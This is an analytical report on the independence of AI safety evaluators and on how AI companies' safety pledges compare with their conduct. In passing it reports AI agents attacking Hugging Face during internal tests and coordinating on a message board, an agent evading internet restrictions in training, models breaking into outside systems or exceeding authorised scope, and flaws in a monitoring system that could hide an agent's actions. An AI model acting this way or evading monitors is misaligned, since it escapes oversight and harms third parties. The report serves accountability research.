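| Institute | Who pays | Access to models | Who can block publication | Staff |
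|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Individual donors and foundations | Needs little | Only MIRI | Its president, Nate Soares, used to work at Google |
| Ai2 | Mainly Paul Allen's fortune, with later money from the US government and Nvidia | Trains its own, sometimes starting from a company's open model | Only Ai2 | Ali Farhadi, who became chief executive in 2023, came from Apple |
| METR | Donors, but no AI companies | Companies grant it | Companies can often require redactions | Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI |
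| DAIR | Foundations such as MacArthur and Ford | Needs little | Only DAIR | Gebru came from Google |
| LawZero | Wealthy donors and foundations | Trains its own | Only LawZero | Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, came from a university |

None of the five gets most of its money from frontier developers, so the first question hardly distinguishes them. METR has the strictest published rule, refusing donations from frontier AI companies and their employees, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. In a fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that several laboratories gave METR continuing access for research even when it wasn't evaluating anything for them. A company could withdraw this access without breaking a contract.

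Access to AI companies and freedom to publish make the bigger difference. MIRI and DAIR can publish whatever they like about OpenAI because OpenAI has given them nothing, but for the same reason they can't say what happens inside the company. METR sometimes can, but it has to negotiate what it may see and publish. An institute that never has to negotiate may still withhold its research. In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new technical research private by default, for fear of speeding up dangerous AI.

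Staff ties to companies are the hardest part of independence to judge. People who have built frontier models know where to look for problems, and Gebru's case shows that a former employee can be a company's sharpest critic. Someone who hopes to be hired by a company has more reason to soften criticism of it. Staff move between research bodies and companies in both directions. Farhadi co-founded a start-up at Ai2, sold it to Apple and worked there before returning to run the institute.

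### FrontierMath, a test that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures progress in AI, accepted funding from OpenAI to build a test of AI models, including OpenAI's own. In November 2024 Epoch published the test, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. It did not mention OpenAI's funding. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper.

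Epoch's managers had known all along that OpenAI was paying, but their contract barred them from naming it until around the o3 launch. They had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, without saying which, and had told others nothing. One contributor complained publicly in January 2025. Six others told Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, that they hadn't known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked, and most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

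OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of the solutions. It had promised not to train its models on them, but only verbally. OpenAI may well have kept that promise, but nobody else could use its score on the problems to check. When OpenAI announced the score, Epoch was still putting together a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

Epoch afterwards promised to disclose industry funding and data access to the public, and to contributors before they start work. It also tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated in December, because the released model was a different version that used less computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed. But Epoch did publish a result that was surely unwelcome to its client. The damage came mostly from the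 secrecy and from OpenAI's access to the answers, and Epoch could have avoided both while taking the same money.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR took no payment when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI decided what METR could look at. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested.

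They received about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and thought, over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board, and interviews with nine researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, study how training had produced the behaviour, or query the main model involved, which the company had locked away. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

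The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, before the investigation, METR wanted a thorough one to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies would work, which might take weeks or months. METR's investigation at OpenAI answered most of the questions about what the agents did, but almost none about why the company's training made them do it.

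OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. When METR pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited the team back and provided nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have refused, and the public would then have had a report based on the smaller set.

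The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the model they used to analyse the transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits to run AI agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR could have found $400,000 elsewhere, since its August funding update reported around $71 million in commitments raised over six months. But it could not have bought the special version of the model that the work required, which lacked the usual limits on hacking topics.

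OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could describe these terms and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. METR stated that OpenAI had not, except where noted in the text.

In a separate exercise in the same weeks, on worse terms, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for flaws in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

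METR also admitted that its relationships with companies affect its work. While writing about Hugging Face, it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with several developers, the same concern had led it to offer them a "silent exit option", apparently a way to withdraw without public notice. Neither case involved payment, so a funding disclosure would not have revealed this influence.

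The results are still better than those of METR's early work with the laboratories. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says readers should not regard GPT-4 or Claude as "audited", because METR first tested them under confidentiality agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation or any right to publish. By May 2026 METR (2026) could write of an Anthropic report on the risks from automated AI research that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", and Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards.

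One reader of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has. After an American plane crash, the airline can't choose the investigators, set the questions or edit the report. Even government evaluators generally have no such power over AI companies. Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

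### The promise of embedded evaluators

Most outside evaluators used to see a model shortly before its release. Their tests are weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere, as Alex Mallen of Redwood explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An evaluator who works inside the company for months could watch the training, read internal documents and ask employees what worries them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026, and wanted evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and the company spoke of "editorial independence".

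Anthropic and OpenAI soon became less generous in the negotiations. As recently as 5 October, both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could take the method to a competitor. Commercially important details are also often the ones that explain a risk.

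One proposed remedy was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but there are few good evaluators, and METR now works with both companies.

Anthropic improved its terms within days. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

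OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The terms vary a great deal from one evaluator to the next.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, after redactions it can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | What Anthropic approves |
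| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | Findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
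| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a research body's independence can depend on detailed terms. Six of Apollo's people will work at OpenAI for four months, so their findings are unlikely to be complete before March 2027. They may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though they can ask to speak to others. If an employee tells them something important, they can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold them merely because they are unfavourable.

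This access is useful, and no law obliged OpenAI to give it, but it is well short of what an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, tied the programme to the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but not for employee-like access.

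Employees may also have become more careful about what they tell outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the three shared. Even so, the dismissals give employees good reason to hesitate before mentioning a problem to Apollo.

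Evaluators' financial ties to the laboratories they assess are also unsettled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator needs to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in 2025 and would easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the loss might matter more to the partners who run the joint business.

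An evaluator can be independent even if the companies it evaluates pay it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay for evaluations, as they do in established industries, so that the field can grow without relying on donors. Companies pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work under legal standards and can lose their licence. For now, the only penalty an AI evaluator faces is losing clients, which makes payment riskier. A buyout is the extreme form of this risk. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

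### What the research on industry money has measured

University researchers depend on AI companies as well. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first published in 2020, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of research with the tobacco industry's. They went through the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding they could determine, 48 (58%) had received money from at least one of 14 large technology companies. Of the 33 researchers who worked on AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie when internships, sabbaticals and joint appointments were also counted.

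The 58% figure excludes 52 researchers. It would be 36% if none of them had taken company money and 74% if all of them had. It also covers whole careers, so a professor who received one small grant 15 years ago counts the same as one whose laboratory depends on Google's funding.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson examined industry's share of research resources in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023). About 21% of new American AI PhDs went to industry in 2004, and nearly 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities. These figures are dated, but they help explain why access to models has become such a problem for academics, who in 2010 could usually build the systems they wanted to criticise.

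*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity, and Larger Recency Bias* (2025), by Max Gnewuch and colleagues, covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. That is far below 58%, mainly because the study counts funding per paper rather than per career. From 2018 to 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another.

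None of this shows that a company distorted a finding. Companies may fund better work, or choose researchers who were already famous and already agreed with them. Detecting bias would require comparing industry-funded studies with other studies of the same question, and medicine has enough of both to try. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. Research on AI safety has few repeated studies of the same question, partly because many of them can be run only by the developer.

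Funding can also influence research without changing any result. If companies pay for work on making chatbots polite and nobody pays for work on whether to build them, every published paper may be honest, but the literature as a whole will still be skewed. Funding data can give some sign of this bias if someone also counts which questions researchers chose. Gifts not earmarked for particular work, like those to the Partnership on AI, are one way to limit the bias.

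### Independent of companies, dependent on a few donors

Philanthropic funding lets an institute avoid relying on money from the companies it studies, but often leaves it dependent on one or two donors. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, in October 2026. Four earlier grants since March 2025, including $70,000 for FrontierMath, bring the total to about $34.6 million. An institute with such a donor can ignore OpenAI's wishes, but it would struggle if the donor lost interest in measuring AI.

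DAIR relies on a different group of foundations, which focus more on civil rights and workers. This gives the field some variety, since one group of donors may fund questions that don't interest the other. But MacArthur supports both DAIR and the Partnership on AI, so a change in one foundation's strategy could affect several bodies at once.

Independence is further complicated because the people most willing to pay for research into the dangers of AI are often early investors in AI. Most of the money Coefficient Giving distributes comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has supported MIRI and LawZero. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received money on the fund's recommendation. Nobody has shown that Moskovitz or Tallinn asked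 for a favourable result, and MIRI wants AI development to stop, which would go against the interests of Anthropic's shareholders.

Anthropic's listing could make this much more common. At the offer price, the co-founders' pledged shares are worth about $112 billion, some 1,600 times what METR raised in its six months. Just 1% of that could finance the whole field of AI safety research for years, and institutes that took it would be poorer whenever Anthropic's share price fell. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier developers would exclude the founders while they work at Anthropic. As published, the rule does not mention founders who have left or early investors who never worked for the company.

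## How public commitments compare with conduct

Outside evaluators can report whether a company keeps its promises only if the promises are clear enough to check. A landlord who promises to look after a building has promised very little, because he and his tenants may disagree for years about what that means. A promise to replace the boiler by 1 October is easier to check, because it names an act and a date and the tenants can look at the boiler themselves. If he also agrees that they can stop paying rent if he misses the date, he loses money by breaking the promise.

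Most promises by AI companies are voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges a company to make, so there is seldom a penalty for breaking them. A company also deserves more credit for keeping a promise that requires a lot of it than for doing what it had already arranged to do.

### Scores for the promises of 2023

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

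OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum may have helped its members, but they are also the large developers most likely to have staff who write such documents.

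These scores measure what companies publish better than what they do. A company that guarded its models well but didn't disclose it got no points, although only one of the eight commitments required publication. Companies also got credit for work that they undermined elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, including some of the eight that had no models that produced either.

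The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from one company, Palantir, which has 0% in the text and 100% in the results table. Whichever Palantir score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

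The study can't show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored them before they signed. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would surely have told their customers that anyway.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gave the experts evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June, and survey answers from five of the companies. The experts graded each company in up to six areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition and with the White House scores.

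| Company | White House promises met by end of 2024 | Safety Index, December 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google (DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 1.17 | 0.65 |

OpenAI's score has fallen by 0.03 points since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), enough to lower its grade from C+ to C. A change that small is meaningless when the score depends on a few people's judgement. Anthropic's score also hardly changed, although between the two editions the company dropped its pledge to pause. One of the experts wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The score averages six areas, so a single promise can't change it much, even if it is the promise that matters most. Readers who look only at the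 grades would miss the main news in the report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreat and described it as a sign that voluntary safety rules were eroding before governments had replaced them.

The Future of Life Institute also relies mainly on what companies disclose. It acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It isn't a neutral observer either, because in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but outsiders can't tell how much weight the experts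 gave them.

### The White House Accord

Wang and colleagues advised governments to ask for precise promises, fit them to each company's business and require published proof. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the Trump administration. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

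A commitment to appoint an auditor is more precise than the 2023 promise to advance AI safety research, because anyone can check whether a company has appointed one. It is much harder to find out whether the auditor is allowed to examine anything important, since the terms OpenAI gave its four assessors varied widely.

The accord adds little to the commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both promised more than two weeks earlier to admit embedded evaluators. It is a bigger commitment for xAI and Meta. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that xAI had no advisory, audit or oversight body for its safety framework, and the institute advised Meta to set up a way of auditing its own framework. If those two companies have real auditors a year from now, the accord will probably be part of the reason.

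### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Individual promises can be better evidence than averages if they were expensive to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to spend 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" on this problem.

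*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team promised this share never received it, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz's summary of the report, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and its computing budget never came close to 20%. A later investigation by The New Yorker put the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

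OpenAI pledged to alignment research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. This was a fixed amount that it could spread over four years, so it could become a smaller share of the company's computing power as the total grew. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed alignment research 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the whole company used 200 units in 2024, those 5 units would be only 2.5% of the total. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it might count alignment work done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge.

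This defence is rather generous. Kahn's sources described refusals rather than a slow schedule, and OpenAI is not known to have published figures that contradict their account. Goldman (2024) reports that OpenAI also broke up the team after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned, and folded its work into other research.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason not to keep the promise, because chips that run alignment experiments can't serve customers at the same time. If a company rents $5 billion of computing a year and gives a fifth of it to alignment, it has $1 billion less computing for its products. Leike wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. Altman has since said he feels out of step with much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article,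 so he may also have stopped believing in the work.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, in September 2023. In it, the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. This pledge did not depend on what competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a promise to consider a delay under certain conditions, one of which is a significant lead over its competitors.

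Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge and was further behind. Models had since become much more capable, so the company was more likely to have to act on the pledge. A pause in training would have left Claude on the market, but competitors with newer models might have won over many of Anthropic's customers.

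In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly. The policy also provides for published, externally reviewed reports on the risks of its models, and the Future of Life Institute's experts still gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework, a B−. But the pledge had never provided for an outsider to judge compliance or for a penalty if Anthropic broke it. Anthropic decided whether its own safety measures were good enough, and it could rewrite the policy if it no longer wanted to meet the requirements.

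The institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some of them cite competitors. One expert pointed out that OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves differently. If every developer has such a clause, one careless company can release all the others from their promises by launching a dangerous model.

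By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. But several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, would all have to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. None of the three promised to stop first or specified what would trigger a pause and who would decide when it was over.

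### Gaps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a similar set of rules, the Preparedness Framework. It requires the company to stop developing a model once it reaches a "critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. The framework doesn't list the safeguards such a model needs, because OpenAI meant to add them before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, by September 2026 OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as critical in hacking and had still not added the safeguards.

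OpenAI took precautions with Astra, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption and additional monitoring, but it chose them when it already had the model and wanted to release it soon. A company that sets its safeguards in advance can't lower them to suit a finished product, which is the main reason to have such a framework. OpenAI recognised the gap in August and said it would update the framework. It had also promised to review it at least once a year. A review doesn't have to lead to changes, but the version in force dated from April 2025 and still described OpenAI as it was before its restructuring.

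In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice. California can fine a company that breaks a framework of this kind. Not For Private Gain found the second document weaker than the first in several ways:

- It leaves out the promise to stop developing a model at the critical level.
- OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for their views, whereas the first framework provides for tests by third parties.
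- It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the first framework also covers those it uses only internally.

OpenAI promised less where breaking its word could cost it money. Lawyers write more cautiously when someone can punish a breach, but the more generous document still probably deserves less trust. The penalty is small for OpenAI, since the law caps fines at $1 million per violation, about what the company earned every ten minutes in late 2026.

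The gap for internal models is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use within the company. OpenAI Report Card adds that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the attack. The dissolutions prove less than the critics suggest, since a company can dissolve a team and keep its people on the same work, but they make it harder to know who is responsible for the framework.

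### The pauses of 2026

The companies have also sometimes held back when no outsider could have forced them to. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said it did this to speed up work on safeguards, such as monitoring models for worrying behaviour during training. Not For Private Gain counts the slowdown as a sign that OpenAI was still following its Preparedness Framework to some extent.

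OpenAI was careful to limit the commercial damage from the pause. In the newsletter describing it, OpenAI said that smaller training runs and customer products were not affected. In the same issue, it reported that business customers now brought in more than half of its revenue and that it would start selling advertising in 31 more European markets the following week.

A second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It also said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when they worked with tools, and would resume training only when it had better safeguards, according to AP and the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade planned for October, because it had not reliably stayed within its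 authorised scope in tests.

OpenAI has not said how much shelving the model cost it. Mint reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, about 20% below its internal goal. That implies a goal of around $62.5 billion and a shortfall of about $1 billion a month. The shelved model and the price war with Anthropic may each explain part of the shortfall. By early December OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers had waited about two months at most.

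Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after finding that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It wrote at the end of August that it had halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn from rewards. It wanted to improve its security and its control over the models. The cost is unknown but does not seem to have been large, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing.

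Both companies deserve some credit, since each paused without waiting for the other. But these were much easier decisions than those they had once promised to make. Each company was responding to an embarrassing accident of its own, left its existing products on sale and had a business interest in avoiding another. Anthropic's old pledge would have required it to stop before anything had gone wrong, for as long as the safety work took, which no frontier developer is known to have done.

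### Brockman's memo and the charge of mission drift

In a December 2026 memo, Greg Brockman made revenue OpenAI's main business metric, replacing its earlier priority, weekly users. According to Mint, the company's new "north star" is "time-discounted revenue", which counts money earned soon as worth more than the same amount earned later.

Brockman gave the example of a marketing budget that would attract more users in one region but more future revenue in another, and said staff should generally choose the one with more revenue. Suppose $10 million could win OpenAI either two million users in Nigeria or 200,000 in Switzerland who would pay far more in total. OpenAI would choose Nigeria under the old measure and Switzerland under the new one. The old measure was also commercial, but it was closer to a mission to benefit all of humanity.

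The memo breaks no promise, and Brockman also told staff to resist any commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission". But nobody has defined what counts as getting in the way, whereas OpenAI can measure its revenue every day. When revenue and the mission conflict, staff will probably find the revenue figure easier to follow.

Critics could cite the memo as evidence of mission drift, a lasting change in what an organisation does, away from its declared purpose and towards its income. The usual argument blames investors for such a change, and it has three premises:

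1. The organisation depends on investors' money.
2. Investors influence its decisions.
3. Because of that influence, it makes different decisions from those it would otherwise have made, and the change lasts.

OpenAI clearly depends on its investors, as the first premise requires. It lost $12.3 billion from its operations in a single quarter. Anthropic depends on its investors less than it did. Lévesque cites a filing in which the company reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of 2026, less than 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. Its huge computing bills may now make it more dependent on its customers than on its investors.

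The best evidence for the second premise is OpenAI's 2024 financing, which would have turned into debt if the company had not restructured. Investors can also influence a company without asking for anything. Brockman wrote his memo partly to prepare staff for the "increasing scrutiny" that a listed company faces, months before OpenAI had any public shareholders. Nine months before its own listing, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but there is no public evidence that an investor wanted it to do so.

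The third premise is the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what the same company would have done without investors. The removal of OpenAI's profit caps probably satisfies it, since a charity with no need for new capital would have had little reason to give up all profit above the caps in exchange for a 26% stake. The other cases are less clear, and there are at least three rival explanations.

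Competition is one explanation for why laboratories retreat from their public commitments, alongside their need for outside investment. Google DeepMind and Meta retreated from their promises to pause although their parent companies could finance them without new investors, and Google also removed the ban on weapons from its AI Principles. A laboratory funded by donations would also have to choose whether to pause while its rivals carried on. The two explanations overlap, since competition makes the work so expensive, but they call for different remedies. A charity or a trust can protect directors from impatient shareholders, but stopping a competitor from releasing a model first would take a rule that binds all laboratories.

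Founders' ambition is another explanation. OpenAI's founders were fighting over control in 2017, before the company had outside shareholders, and Anthropic's founders have arranged to be able to outvote their outside shareholders. Ambition could keep a company racing even if its investors would tolerate a delay. This is difficult to test, because founders who sincerely believe they are the safest people to build AI will also want to win.

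The last explanation is that companies honestly change their minds, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when it had nothing to gain financially. Two signs can help identify such cases: the company announces and explains the change before acting on it, and at least some of its changes cost it money. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show both signs. Anthropic explained its new policy on pausing, but the change was in its commercial interest. OpenAI's failure to provide the promised chips shows neither sign, since the team apparently found out when it asked for them.

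Companies with very different owners retreated from promises to pause, so competition is probably the best explanation for that retreat. Dependence on investors better explains OpenAI's restructuring and the Brockman memo.

### What three companies can show about structure

If competition is the main cause, a company's legal structure should make little difference to its conduct. Lévesque reaches that conclusion in her report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She compares Google, an ordinary company, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and finds that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market".

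In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) claims that structure alone does not force AI companies to keep to their missions, and that structures meant to balance commercial ambitions with wider responsibilities can't withstand financial pressure. A single failure is enough to establish the first claim, and OpenAI's board failed in this way in November 2023, when it had full legal control but couldn't make its decision last. The second claim is much broader, and establishing it would require knowing what the same companies would have done with different structures.

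Three companies are too few to establish that a special governance structure has no effect on whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose an ordinary company like Google has an 80% chance of breaking a costly promise, and a special structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's halves this to 40%. The chance that all three would break such a promise is then about 13% (80% × 40% × 40%), compared with about 51% (80% × 80% × 80%) if structure had no effect. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely, and then saw all three companies break their promises, should be about 80% sure that structure has no effect. If a special structure reduced the chance only to 60%, that person should be just 64% sure.

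Even these figures are too high, because the calculation treats the three companies as independent. They compete and watch one another, so one broken promise makes the next more likely. They also differ in age, wealth and leadership, which makes them hard to compare. OpenAI could be compared with itself before and after each change of structure, but by the time it removed the profit caps, ChatGPT had changed almost everything else about the company.

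The three also behaved differently from one another at times. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. That same month, it lost a Pentagon contract because it kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (Strover, 2026) recounts that the work went to OpenAI, whose lead robotics researcher resigned over it.

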